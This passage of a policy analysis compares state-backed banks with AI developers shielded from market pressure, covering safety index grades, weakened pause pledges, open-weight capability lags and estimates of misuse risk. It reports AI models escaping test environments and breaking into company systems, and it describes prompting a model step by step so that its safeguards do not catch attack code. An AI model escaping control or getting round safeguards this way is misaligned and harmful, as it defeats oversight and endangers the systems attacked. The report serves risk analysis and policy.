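The pattern is clearer for deposits. Among the 22 state banks, deposits grew about 3.4 points faster for each additional point of risk, and the relationship holds after adjusting for size. Among the 17 private banks, they grew about 8.5 points more slowly for each additional point of risk, although that estimate is less certain. One large company, Infosys, moved 10 billion rupees from the private bank ICICI to the State Bank of India. Deposits at state banks grew by 24.1% in the year to March 2009, while growth at private banks fell from 19.9% to 8.0%.

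Acharya and Kulkarni interpret this as a response to the guarantee, since the state was more likely to rescue the riskier of its banks. The government later gave the most new capital, about 31 billion rupees, to IDBI, which had the highest risk score among the state banks. Depositors who expected such rescues had no reason to punish recklessness. The study doesn't show that the guarantee caused the state banks to take more risk beforehand. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, which covers 781 banks in 90 countries, comes closer to showing such an effect. It found that banks had more debt and riskier assets when market participants thought the state was likely to support them. The same was true of banks whose competitors were likely to get support, so shielding one firm may also make its rivals less careful.

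Investors in China long assumed that the state would rescue any bank, though no law required it to, until regulators took over the small Baoshang Bank on 24 May 2019. Liu, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Let a Small Bank Fail*, found that funding then became more expensive for small banks relative to large ones, and that several got into difficulty. They attribute this to lost confidence in rescues, not to greater awareness of risk. Investors who react this way may also charge a careful small bank more, which gives it little reward for being careful.

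### Turkish shareholders react to bad loans

Evidence from Turkey suggests that state ownership doesn't always make investors inattentive. *Capital Market Discipline and Bank Credit Risk* (Bayram, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) covers seven listed banks, two of them state-owned, between 2008 and 2021. When a bank's share of bad loans rose, its share price became more volatile, and the effect was stronger at the state-owned banks. Option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move, showed a similar difference after Covid-19 broke out.

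Shareholders have reasons to worry about a state-owned bank even if its depositors don't. A guarantee of the bank's debts doesn't protect its share price. The government may also tell the bank to keep lending in a recession to support the economy, and small shareholders can't outvote the government. Shareholders in a listed AI developer with state backing may have similar reasons to worry, since they could lose money on a scandal that the state helps the company survive.

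But volatility includes rises in a share's price as well as falls, so a share that jumps on hopes of a rescue also counts as volatile. Bayram and colleagues measured the market's reaction, not whether the banks then lent more carefully. The result also reversed for general-purpose consumer loans, perhaps because state banks often restructured overdue ones. The sample included only two state-owned banks, so peculiarities of either could have produced much of the difference. The Turkish study therefore weakens the claim that investors ignore risk at state-owned firms, but it is little evidence that investors' attention restrains those firms.

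### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Bank losses fall largely on people who have contracts with the bank, such as depositors, bondholders and shareholders. If the state stops protecting them, they have a reason to monitor the bank. A banking crisis also hurts outsiders, but the bank's creditors usually lose money in the same failure. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital may have no contract with the developer, and the developer's investors may lose nothing. Making investors bear the developer's losses would then give them little reason to prevent the attack, unless a court or regulator made the developer pay.

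The small developer in the earlier invented example had no commercial reason to buy the safeguard even without a backer, so withdrawing the backer's support would have changed nothing. The German reform worked better because safer lending reduced losses that the banks and their creditors would otherwise have borne themselves.

Risk is also easier to measure in banking, because a borrower either repays a loan or doesn't, and analysts have decades of defaults to learn from. Yet two careful teams still disagree about what happened to the German savings banks. AI testers have far less to work with, as the Japanese institute's misleading first score for GLM-5.3 showed. Even an accurate test of a model's abilities wouldn't show how much harm people will cause with it. Investors can't reliably price a risk that specialists measure this poorly.

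The banking studies apply best to a developer that expects the state to cover its losses, and less well to one funded by its founder, as DeepSeek long was. For an AI division inside a large company, the closest evidence is in *Implicit guarantees and bank stability*. It reports that foreign subsidiaries became much more likely to default after regulators stopped their parent banks from supporting them, especially where private and official oversight was weak. This suggests that losing its backer could make a developer less safe if nobody else is watching it. For example, a laboratory that suddenly has six months' money left might release a model early to attract customers.

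The German experience also suggests that governments should be careful about announcing the end of support years in advance. The Landesbanken borrowed as much as they could while the guarantee lasted, and an AI developer might similarly rush to publish models while the state was still paying. Banks can partly undo the damage from such a rush. The average savings-bank loan had four to five years left to run, so a bank that became choosier could replace most of its risky loans within a few years. But a government that ends a developer's subsidies can't withdraw the models the developer has already published.

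## Are insulated developers less careful in practice?

The banking studies compared the same banks before and after they lost a guarantee. The best evidence on AI developers instead compares different companies at one time. It comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts grade the safety practices of nine leading developers for the index.

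Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities
- current harms
- safety frameworks, meaning published policies on which abilities would make a company add safeguards or stop
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
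- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, using fixed standards rather than a curve. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

### The nine scores

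The table adds a judgement of how insulated each company was in June 2026, based on how much revenue and capital it stood to lose through unsafe conduct.

| Developer | Score | Insulation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Low | Sells closed models, mostly to businesses; needed outside investors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Low | Sells closed models; needs outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | High | Captive distribution; advertising profits |
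| Meta | 1.32 | High | Captive distribution; advertising profits |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Medium | Publishes weights, but needs paying customers and shareholders |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | High | Publishes many weights; belongs to a large e-commerce group |
| xAI | 0.65 | Medium | Captive distribution through X, but needed outside investors |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | High | Publishes weights; its founder was still paying for it |
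| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | Medium | Publishes weights, but sells to businesses |

The average score is 2.47 for low insulation, 0.62 for medium and 1.17 for high, so care does not fall steadily as insulation rises. Anthropic and OpenAI score far above the other seven companies, which average 0.93. Among those seven, the more insulated companies score slightly higher.

If insulation were unrelated to the scores, the two least insulated companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, would still take the top two places one time in 36. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but anything else the two companies have in common would explain their lead equally well. The averages also depend heavily on single judgements because there are so few companies. Moving Mistral to the low-insulation group because of its business customers would cut that group's average from 2.47 to 1.76.

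### Why Google scores well and Mistral comes last

Google has captive distribution, profits from another business and founders whom shareholders can't remove, yet it comes third. This may be partly because it also sells Gemini to businesses through its cloud service. Safety tests also cost it little relative to its revenue. Google shares the top grade for risk assessment, a C+, but gets only a C− for governance. The experts couldn't tell who at Google could stop a release without its top executives' agreement. Google seems willing to pay for tests but less willing to let anyone act on the results against management's wishes.

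Mistral has the customers who are supposed to make developers careful, but it failed five of the six domains. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics". Mistral's customers have apparently not made it publish a safety framework, perhaps because they too care mainly about harm to themselves.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral replied that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever controls they need. This is partly fair, because one indicator concerns whether a developer stops users from training away its safeguards, which is hardly possible once it has published the weights. But an open-weight developer can still test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers.

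The four companies known mainly for open weights average 0.64, and the other five average 1.78. Publishing weights therefore goes with low scores more consistently than captive distribution does. But three of those four are Chinese, so the difference could partly reflect how Chinese companies deal with their government and the public.

### Does the index measure care or disclosure?

A company can be careful without publishing much. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from secrecy, and that it has to take companies' own reports as true. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the four lowest scores.

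This could exaggerate the effect of commercial pressure. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has a reason to publish reassuring documents whether or not it is more careful. If disclosure were the whole explanation, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their lead in domains that depend less on what companies publish. The averages below use the numerical value of each domain's letter grade.

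| Domain | Anthropic and OpenAI | Other seven | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 2.50 | 0.53 | 1.97 |
| Information sharing | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Risk assessment | 2.30 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.50 | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| Current harms | 2.35 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Existential safety | 1.30 | 0.14 | 1.16 |

The grades for current harms rely more on outside benchmarks and known incidents, such as the sexualised images that contributed to xAI's F. The gap in these grades is smaller than in information sharing but still large, so disclosure probably explains only part of the lead.

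The other companies' ranking changes more. Z.ai and Alibaba each get a C− for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta's D−. The experts marked Meta down partly for its record on children's safety. But the evidence predates GLM-5.3 and its weak safeguards, so Z.ai might get a lower grade now.

The choice of experts could also matter. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and another records whether the company answered the survey.

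These views probably lower everyone's grades more than they favour Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts' worries about catastrophe should affect grades most in existential safety, where the two companies' lead is smallest, though the lead is small partly because six of the nine companies got an F. The panel also includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so it is not exclusively Western.

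### Signatures, frameworks and tests

The index also records facts that don't depend on the experts' opinions, such as which companies signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary guidelines for complying with its AI Act. The last column below summarises the panel's view of the tests that companies published for their flagship models. Companies have since replaced most of those models.

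| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | Safety framework | Tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Published | Documented |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Published | Documented |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Published | Documented in less detail |
| Meta | Signed | Declined | Published | Documented, but not for manipulation |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Published | Large gaps |
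| Z.ai | Signed | No public position | None | Little or nothing |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | None | Little or nothing |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | None | Little or nothing |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | None | Little or nothing |

A signature is weak evidence of care. Mistral signed both documents, and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but neither has published the framework that the Seoul signatories promised. A framework doesn't guarantee much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. xAI's framework names nobody who decides on releases, and it allows the company to go ahead if the expected benefits outweigh the risks found in testing.

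All five companies with frameworks are American or American-owned, and three of them have captive distribution. Law may explain this pattern better than commercial pressure does, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's framework dates from 2023, before those laws, but several companies have expanded theirs as legal deadlines approached.

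Chinese developers must file information about their algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before launch, but the public doesn't necessarily see the results. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also signed safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute, which one of the index's experts called generic. So the lack of a public framework is weaker evidence of carelessness in China than in France. But these filings mostly concern content and data, and no binding Chinese rule yet deals specifically with the most extreme risks.

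In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all agreed with the White House to adopt internal controls and independent audits. This pledge, the newest in America, doesn't distinguish between the companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the agreement came with no means of enforcement.

### Can commercial pressure make developers less careful?

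Customers and investors may punish a developer for being reckless, but they also push it to release quickly, since customers can leave within days if a rival releases a better model first. An insulated developer may have less reason to hurry. On this view, shielding developers from the market could make them safer.

The earlier invented example shows when this is likely. The safeguard was worth 0.6% of a year's revenue to a developer without a backer. Suppose now that it costs nothing to build but delays a model, and that the developer loses sales to a rival in the meantime. It is worth having only if the delay costs less than

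0.6% × 365 days = about two days' sales

This limit is the same for large and small developers, and for one whose backer covers 90% of its losses, as long as the backer also covers losses from delay. Market exposure gives a developer more reason to spend on safety, but no more reason to wait. That could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI test their models more thoroughly than most other developers but are no more willing to commit to stopping.

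Some evidence suggests that companies exposed to commercial pressure have rushed. Duball describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Huamani and Chan (2026) write in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition has driven some of the leaps in AI and is now an obstacle to slowing down.

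OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company wouldn't go public this year. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman said OpenAI has too much safety work to do and can do it better as a private company. Altman may have had other reasons to delay, but his explanation contradicts the idea that more investors would make OpenAI more careful.

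### Four companies weaken their pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic's pledge was the best known. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the protections that each required. The company promised to pause if it reached a level without those protections. The third version, released on 24 February (Anthropic 2026), separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are riskier, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve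 the decision.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also gave a political reason, that governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth first.

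OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to risks other developers' models already pose. It may do so only if the change doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI discloses it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developers'. The implied reasoning is that restraint achieves less once someone else has released a similar model.

The index's experts judged that Google had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has argued that without regulation, no company can slow down alone. Meta retreated too, although its advertising profits would let it wait longer than almost anyone.

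Google's and Meta's retreats are evidence against the idea that insulation makes developers patient. A company that can withstand losing customers may still want to be first, for prestige, to attract researchers, or because its founder believes the winner will take everything. Anthropic's change may also matter less than it seems. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop such policies, argues that a large voluntary pause was never one of their core goals.

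Under the new conditions, one careless developer can affect the others. If an insulated company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may, within limits, relax its own safeguards, and Anthropic has a stronger argument for not pausing. Banks responded in a similar way when their competitors could expect a rescue. Comparing the two groups' scores could therefore understate the harm from insulation, because insulation would lower standards in both groups.

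Competition also limits the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China.

### What else could explain the scores?

Google's score shows that an insulated developer can be more careful than most, and Mistral's shows that having business customers isn't enough to make a developer careful. The scores are consistent with commercial pressure making Anthropic and OpenAI more careful, but they can't establish that it did.

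A developer's attention to safety may cause its exposure to commercial pressure rather than result from it. Anthropic's reputation for safety, for example, may have attracted the business customers who now expose it to that pressure. Size also matters. Mistral and Z.ai are far smaller than OpenAI, so they would have less reason to pay for safety work even if their customers were just as demanding.

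Leaders also make a difference. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it changed the leadership of its AI work in 2025 and published a more detailed framework. It had the same captive users and advertising profits throughout, so a change in insulation can't explain the improvement.

A better test would follow one developer as its insulation changed. Z.ai comes closest. After the previous index, published in December 2025, it sold shares to the public and came to depend much more on customers who pay by use. Its grade then fell from D to D−. This is evidence against market discipline, but the institute had added two indicators and a new expert between the two editions, and Z.ai had been listed for only about five months, whereas the German savings banks had several years to change their lending.

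## How much of the frontier risk comes from insulated developers?

There is no agreed figure for how much of the risk from frontier AI comes from insulated developers. An estimate would depend on how capable their models are, how widely the models have spread, how well the safeguards work, and how much harm the models add beyond what was already possible with other tools, which is called marginal risk. A careless developer adds little risk if its models are weak or few people use them. Researchers have measured capability fairly well, safeguards and spread only in places, and marginal risk hardly at all. The answer also differs so much between deliberate misuse, loss of control and use by states that one overall percentage would mean little.

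### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to compare groups of models is the capability lag, the time between one group reaching a level of ability and another group reaching it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It used its own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and proceeded as follows:

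1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better.
3. Count the days since that date, and average the result over the whole period.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. The gap in points supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the frontier since September 2024.

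For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32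 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may get stuck through bad planning rather than an inability to hack.

CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months. It used a method from school testing, which estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time:

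chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point gap, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

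CAISI used the same method to match GLM-5.2 with a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares models by how far they got through The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

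The figures from autumn are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes the lag of six to seven months on cyber skills that Barry reported in October. It also includes a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test, published in September, that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Why do the estimates disagree?

The same model can appear two months or eight months behind the frontier, depending on who measures it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, into months, and the second row below uses that conversion.

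| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own scores | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |

Much of the difference comes from whether developers could see the test in advance. On public competition math problems, CAISI scored both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On its own unpublished software test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on public questions or similar ones, and a test on which every good model scores nearly 100% can't show much difference between them.

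*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. It sets several score thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests, and because testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosts, whose errors can lower the scores. But the lag on real work could also be longer than any of these figures, because benchmarks capture real work poorly and closed developers get feedback on it from business customers.

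Whether open models are catching up is harder to establish than how far behind they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. DeepSeek's V3 marks the peak, and its R1, released less than four weeks later, marks the low point. A comparison that starts from V3 can therefore show the lag shrinking, while one that starts from R1 shows it growing.

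All these estimates also date the closed models that today's open-weight models match, so they can't be used to predict when someone will publish an open-weight equivalent of today's best closed model. AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since repeated part of that jump, about five months after Mythos Preview.

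### Models that closed laboratories don't release

Epoch AI expects its figure to understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because a benchmark can only compare models that testers can use. Open-weight models are public by definition, but closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and give it no score.

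Suppose a closed laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. An open-weight model seven months behind the released frontier is then ten months behind the best model in existence. The three-month figure is invented, and the true delay varies from model to model.

An unreleased model adds little risk of misuse by outsiders unless someone steals it, but it could still escape its developer's control. The released frontier is therefore the right comparison for misuse, and the unreleased frontier for loss of control.

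### How widely do people use these models?

Nobody can count the private copies of an open-weight model, so measures of spread are much worse than measures of capability. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on the leading repository, but that share leaves out closed models, which can't be downloaded. DoorDash alone runs 25 families of Chinese models, but that number doesn't show how much it uses them compared with the closed models it also runs on. Routing services such as OpenRouter can count the requests that pass through them, but not those that companies send to models on their own servers.

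Price gives some idea of how widely these models could be used. A full run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. But the extra runs help only if they fail for different reasons, and DeepSeek V4 Pro usually made less progress than older closed models.

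Developers under commercial pressure also publish open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google publishes the Gemma models. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, well below Kimi K2.6, so the most capable downloadable models still come from insulated developers.

Computing power is another way to judge how much of the frontier each group holds. Epoch has estimated how much was used to train some models, and the table shows one recent model from each of seven developers.

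| Developer | Model | Training computing (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | 500 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 15 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 |

The four Chinese developers account for 29.4 of the 628.4 units, or about 5%. Epoch calls its estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, and the models date from different months, so only the broad proportions are reliable. Spending suggests a similar imbalance, since SpaceX's AI business invested about as much in the third quarter of 2026 as DeepSeek raised in its latest funding round.

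Computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, though. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index with about 1/86 of the computing power used for Grok 4, which had scored 147.4 six months earlier. A developer that follows others can reach the same level with much less computing power. Computing power matters more for which developer reaches that level first, and for how many copies of a model a developer can run at once.

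### What has gone wrong so far?

The most damaging recorded attack with models from insulated developers came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. By mid-October it had affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, whose exposed data included incomes and loan limits. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls it the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

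*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike identified the models the attacker used. The attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that searches networks for weaknesses by itself, mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models. All three models came from developers with medium or high insulation, though one of the tools came from Anthropic.

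CrowdStrike learned this only because the attacker left folders of session records open on the internet. If the attacker had hidden them, nobody might have known which models were involved.

The attacker may not have needed open weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. DeepSeek could in principle have noticed and stopped the requests if the reseller passed them on to DeepSeek's own servers, but only the reseller could have done so if it ran its own copy.

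| Incident | Models | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, September–October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | Someone used AI agents to steal data | CrowdStrike traced the models from records the attacker had left exposed |
| Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Open-source AI agents | Someone automated a cyberattack | Researchers at the security company Dream found it |
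| Vapor Panda spying campaign, October 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | A spying group attacked valuable targets | CrowdStrike identified it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models | The models left a test environment and broke into the company's systems | OpenAI disclosed it |

Axios reported the Taiwanese case, which is weak evidence about open-weight developers because open-source agent software can run on a closed model. The Korea Times (2026) reported the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face's staff investigated with GLM-5.2. They therefore used an insulated developer's model to deal with a problem caused by a company that depends heavily on customers and investors.

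OpenAI's agents caused other incidents, including a breach of Australia's Medicare system. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly left its test environment, so loss of control is not confined to closed laboratories.

In the known cases, people used models from insulated developers as tools, while OpenAI's models did things their developer had not intended. But the known cases are a poor guide to how many of each kind there have been. DeepSeek can't see what a downloaded copy of its model does, and the victims of an attack rarely learn which model the attacker used, so open-weight models are probably behind more attacks than anyone has recorded. OpenAI can see what its agents do on its own servers and has disclosed some failures, but a closed laboratory can also keep quiet about an accident inside its own systems, so the count of those could be too low as well.

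### What do the models add?

An attacker who couldn't get one model might use another, or attack without AI. South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October, or 23%. A skilled attacker might have broken into some of them without AI. But South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now makes hacking easy even for people without specialised skills. If Lee is right, the models add to the risk mainly by increasing the number of people who can attack.

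So far, that increase is hard to see in the totals. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more intrusions than a year earlier, after a 27% rise the year before. The new count includes automated attacks that earlier ones left out, so the rise would have been smaller under the old definition. CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. A count of intrusions would not measure any harm from this added complexity.

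For several months after each advance, closed models are the only source of the new ability, and their safeguards determine whether criminals can use it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that downloadable models have made it pointless to dispute who should get access to Anthropic's Mythos. If so, a closed model adds little risk of misuse, because attackers already have something comparable. But Kimi K3, a downloadable model released a few weeks after Uren wrote, completed AISI's simulated attack far less often than the best closed models.

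Any one insulated developer adds less risk than all of them together. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If Moonshot had never published Kimi K3, attackers could still have used GLM-5.2, which scored about three-quarters as high. The lost capability might include the step that makes an attack work, but persuading one developer to hold back achieves much less than persuading all of them.

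Open-weight models also help defenders, and the estimate should subtract that benefit. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that an extortion gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch's work on GLM-5.3 supports Papadatos's view for software updates. The model built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

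### Deliberate misuse by criminals

For misuse, the share depends mainly on how safeguards compare with capability. A rough estimate can use this formula:

completed attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success

The chance of success comes from tests of The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 completed the attack in 10% of attempts and the two best closed models averaged 65% with their main safeguards off. The calculation assumes that every attempt with an open-weight model gets past the safeguards, since users can remove them. AISI and CAISI were able to use Kimi K3 for attacks even with its safeguards in place. Nobody has a reliable figure, across all developers, for how often attempts get past closed models' safeguards, so the table tries several and shows the share of completed attacks that would come from open-weight models in each case.

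| Attempts that get past a closed model's safeguards | Equal attempts on both kinds of model | Four times as many attempts on closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 43% |
| 20% | 43% | 16% |

If attackers try open-weight and closed models equally often, open-weight models account for more than half of the completed attacks as long as closed models' safeguards stop at least 85% of attempts. Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques never got past Claude's safeguards, suggest that the best safeguards stop more than that. Criminals also have a reason to prefer models that don't refuse, as the South Korean attacker seems to have done. The upper rows of the table and the column with equal attempts are therefore more plausible than the rest, and they show an open-weight share of this kind of misuse well above half.

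This estimate has serious limits because the simulated network had no active defenders, the attacker already had a way in, and Kimi K3's success rate rests on ten attempts. The formula also counts every completed attack as equally harmful. If the worst attacks need abilities that only the best closed models have, open-weight models account for a smaller share of the harm than of the attacks, at least until they catch up.

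Safeguards can also look better than they are. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used known tricks to get past its safeguards. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build attack code step by step without saying what the code was for. The second result is more relevant to real misuse because attackers don't need to state a purpose.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. Answering more questions is a sign of weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show that the answers would help someone make a weapon. No one can yet quantify insulated developers' share of the biological risk.

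### Loss of control over the most capable models

If the danger is that a very capable model escapes its developer's control, the first developers to build such a model matter most. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models were four to 14 months behind. Closed laboratories also have unreleased models and most of the computing power. If the first model that people can't control causes a disaster within weeks, open-weight and Chinese state-backed developers account for almost none of the risk.

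Their share rises if the danger lasts longer. Suppose that closed laboratories reach a dangerous level of ability first, that open-weight developers reach it some months later, and that each group then carries a constant risk of an accident every month. After a year, the open-weight share of the accumulated risk is

(12 − lag) × h / ((12 − lag) × h + 12)

where h is how many times riskier each month is with open-weight developers than with closed laboratories.

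| Lag | Equal risk per month (h = 1) | Three times the risk per month (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% | 67% |
| 8 months | 25% | 50% |
| 10 months | 14% | 33% |

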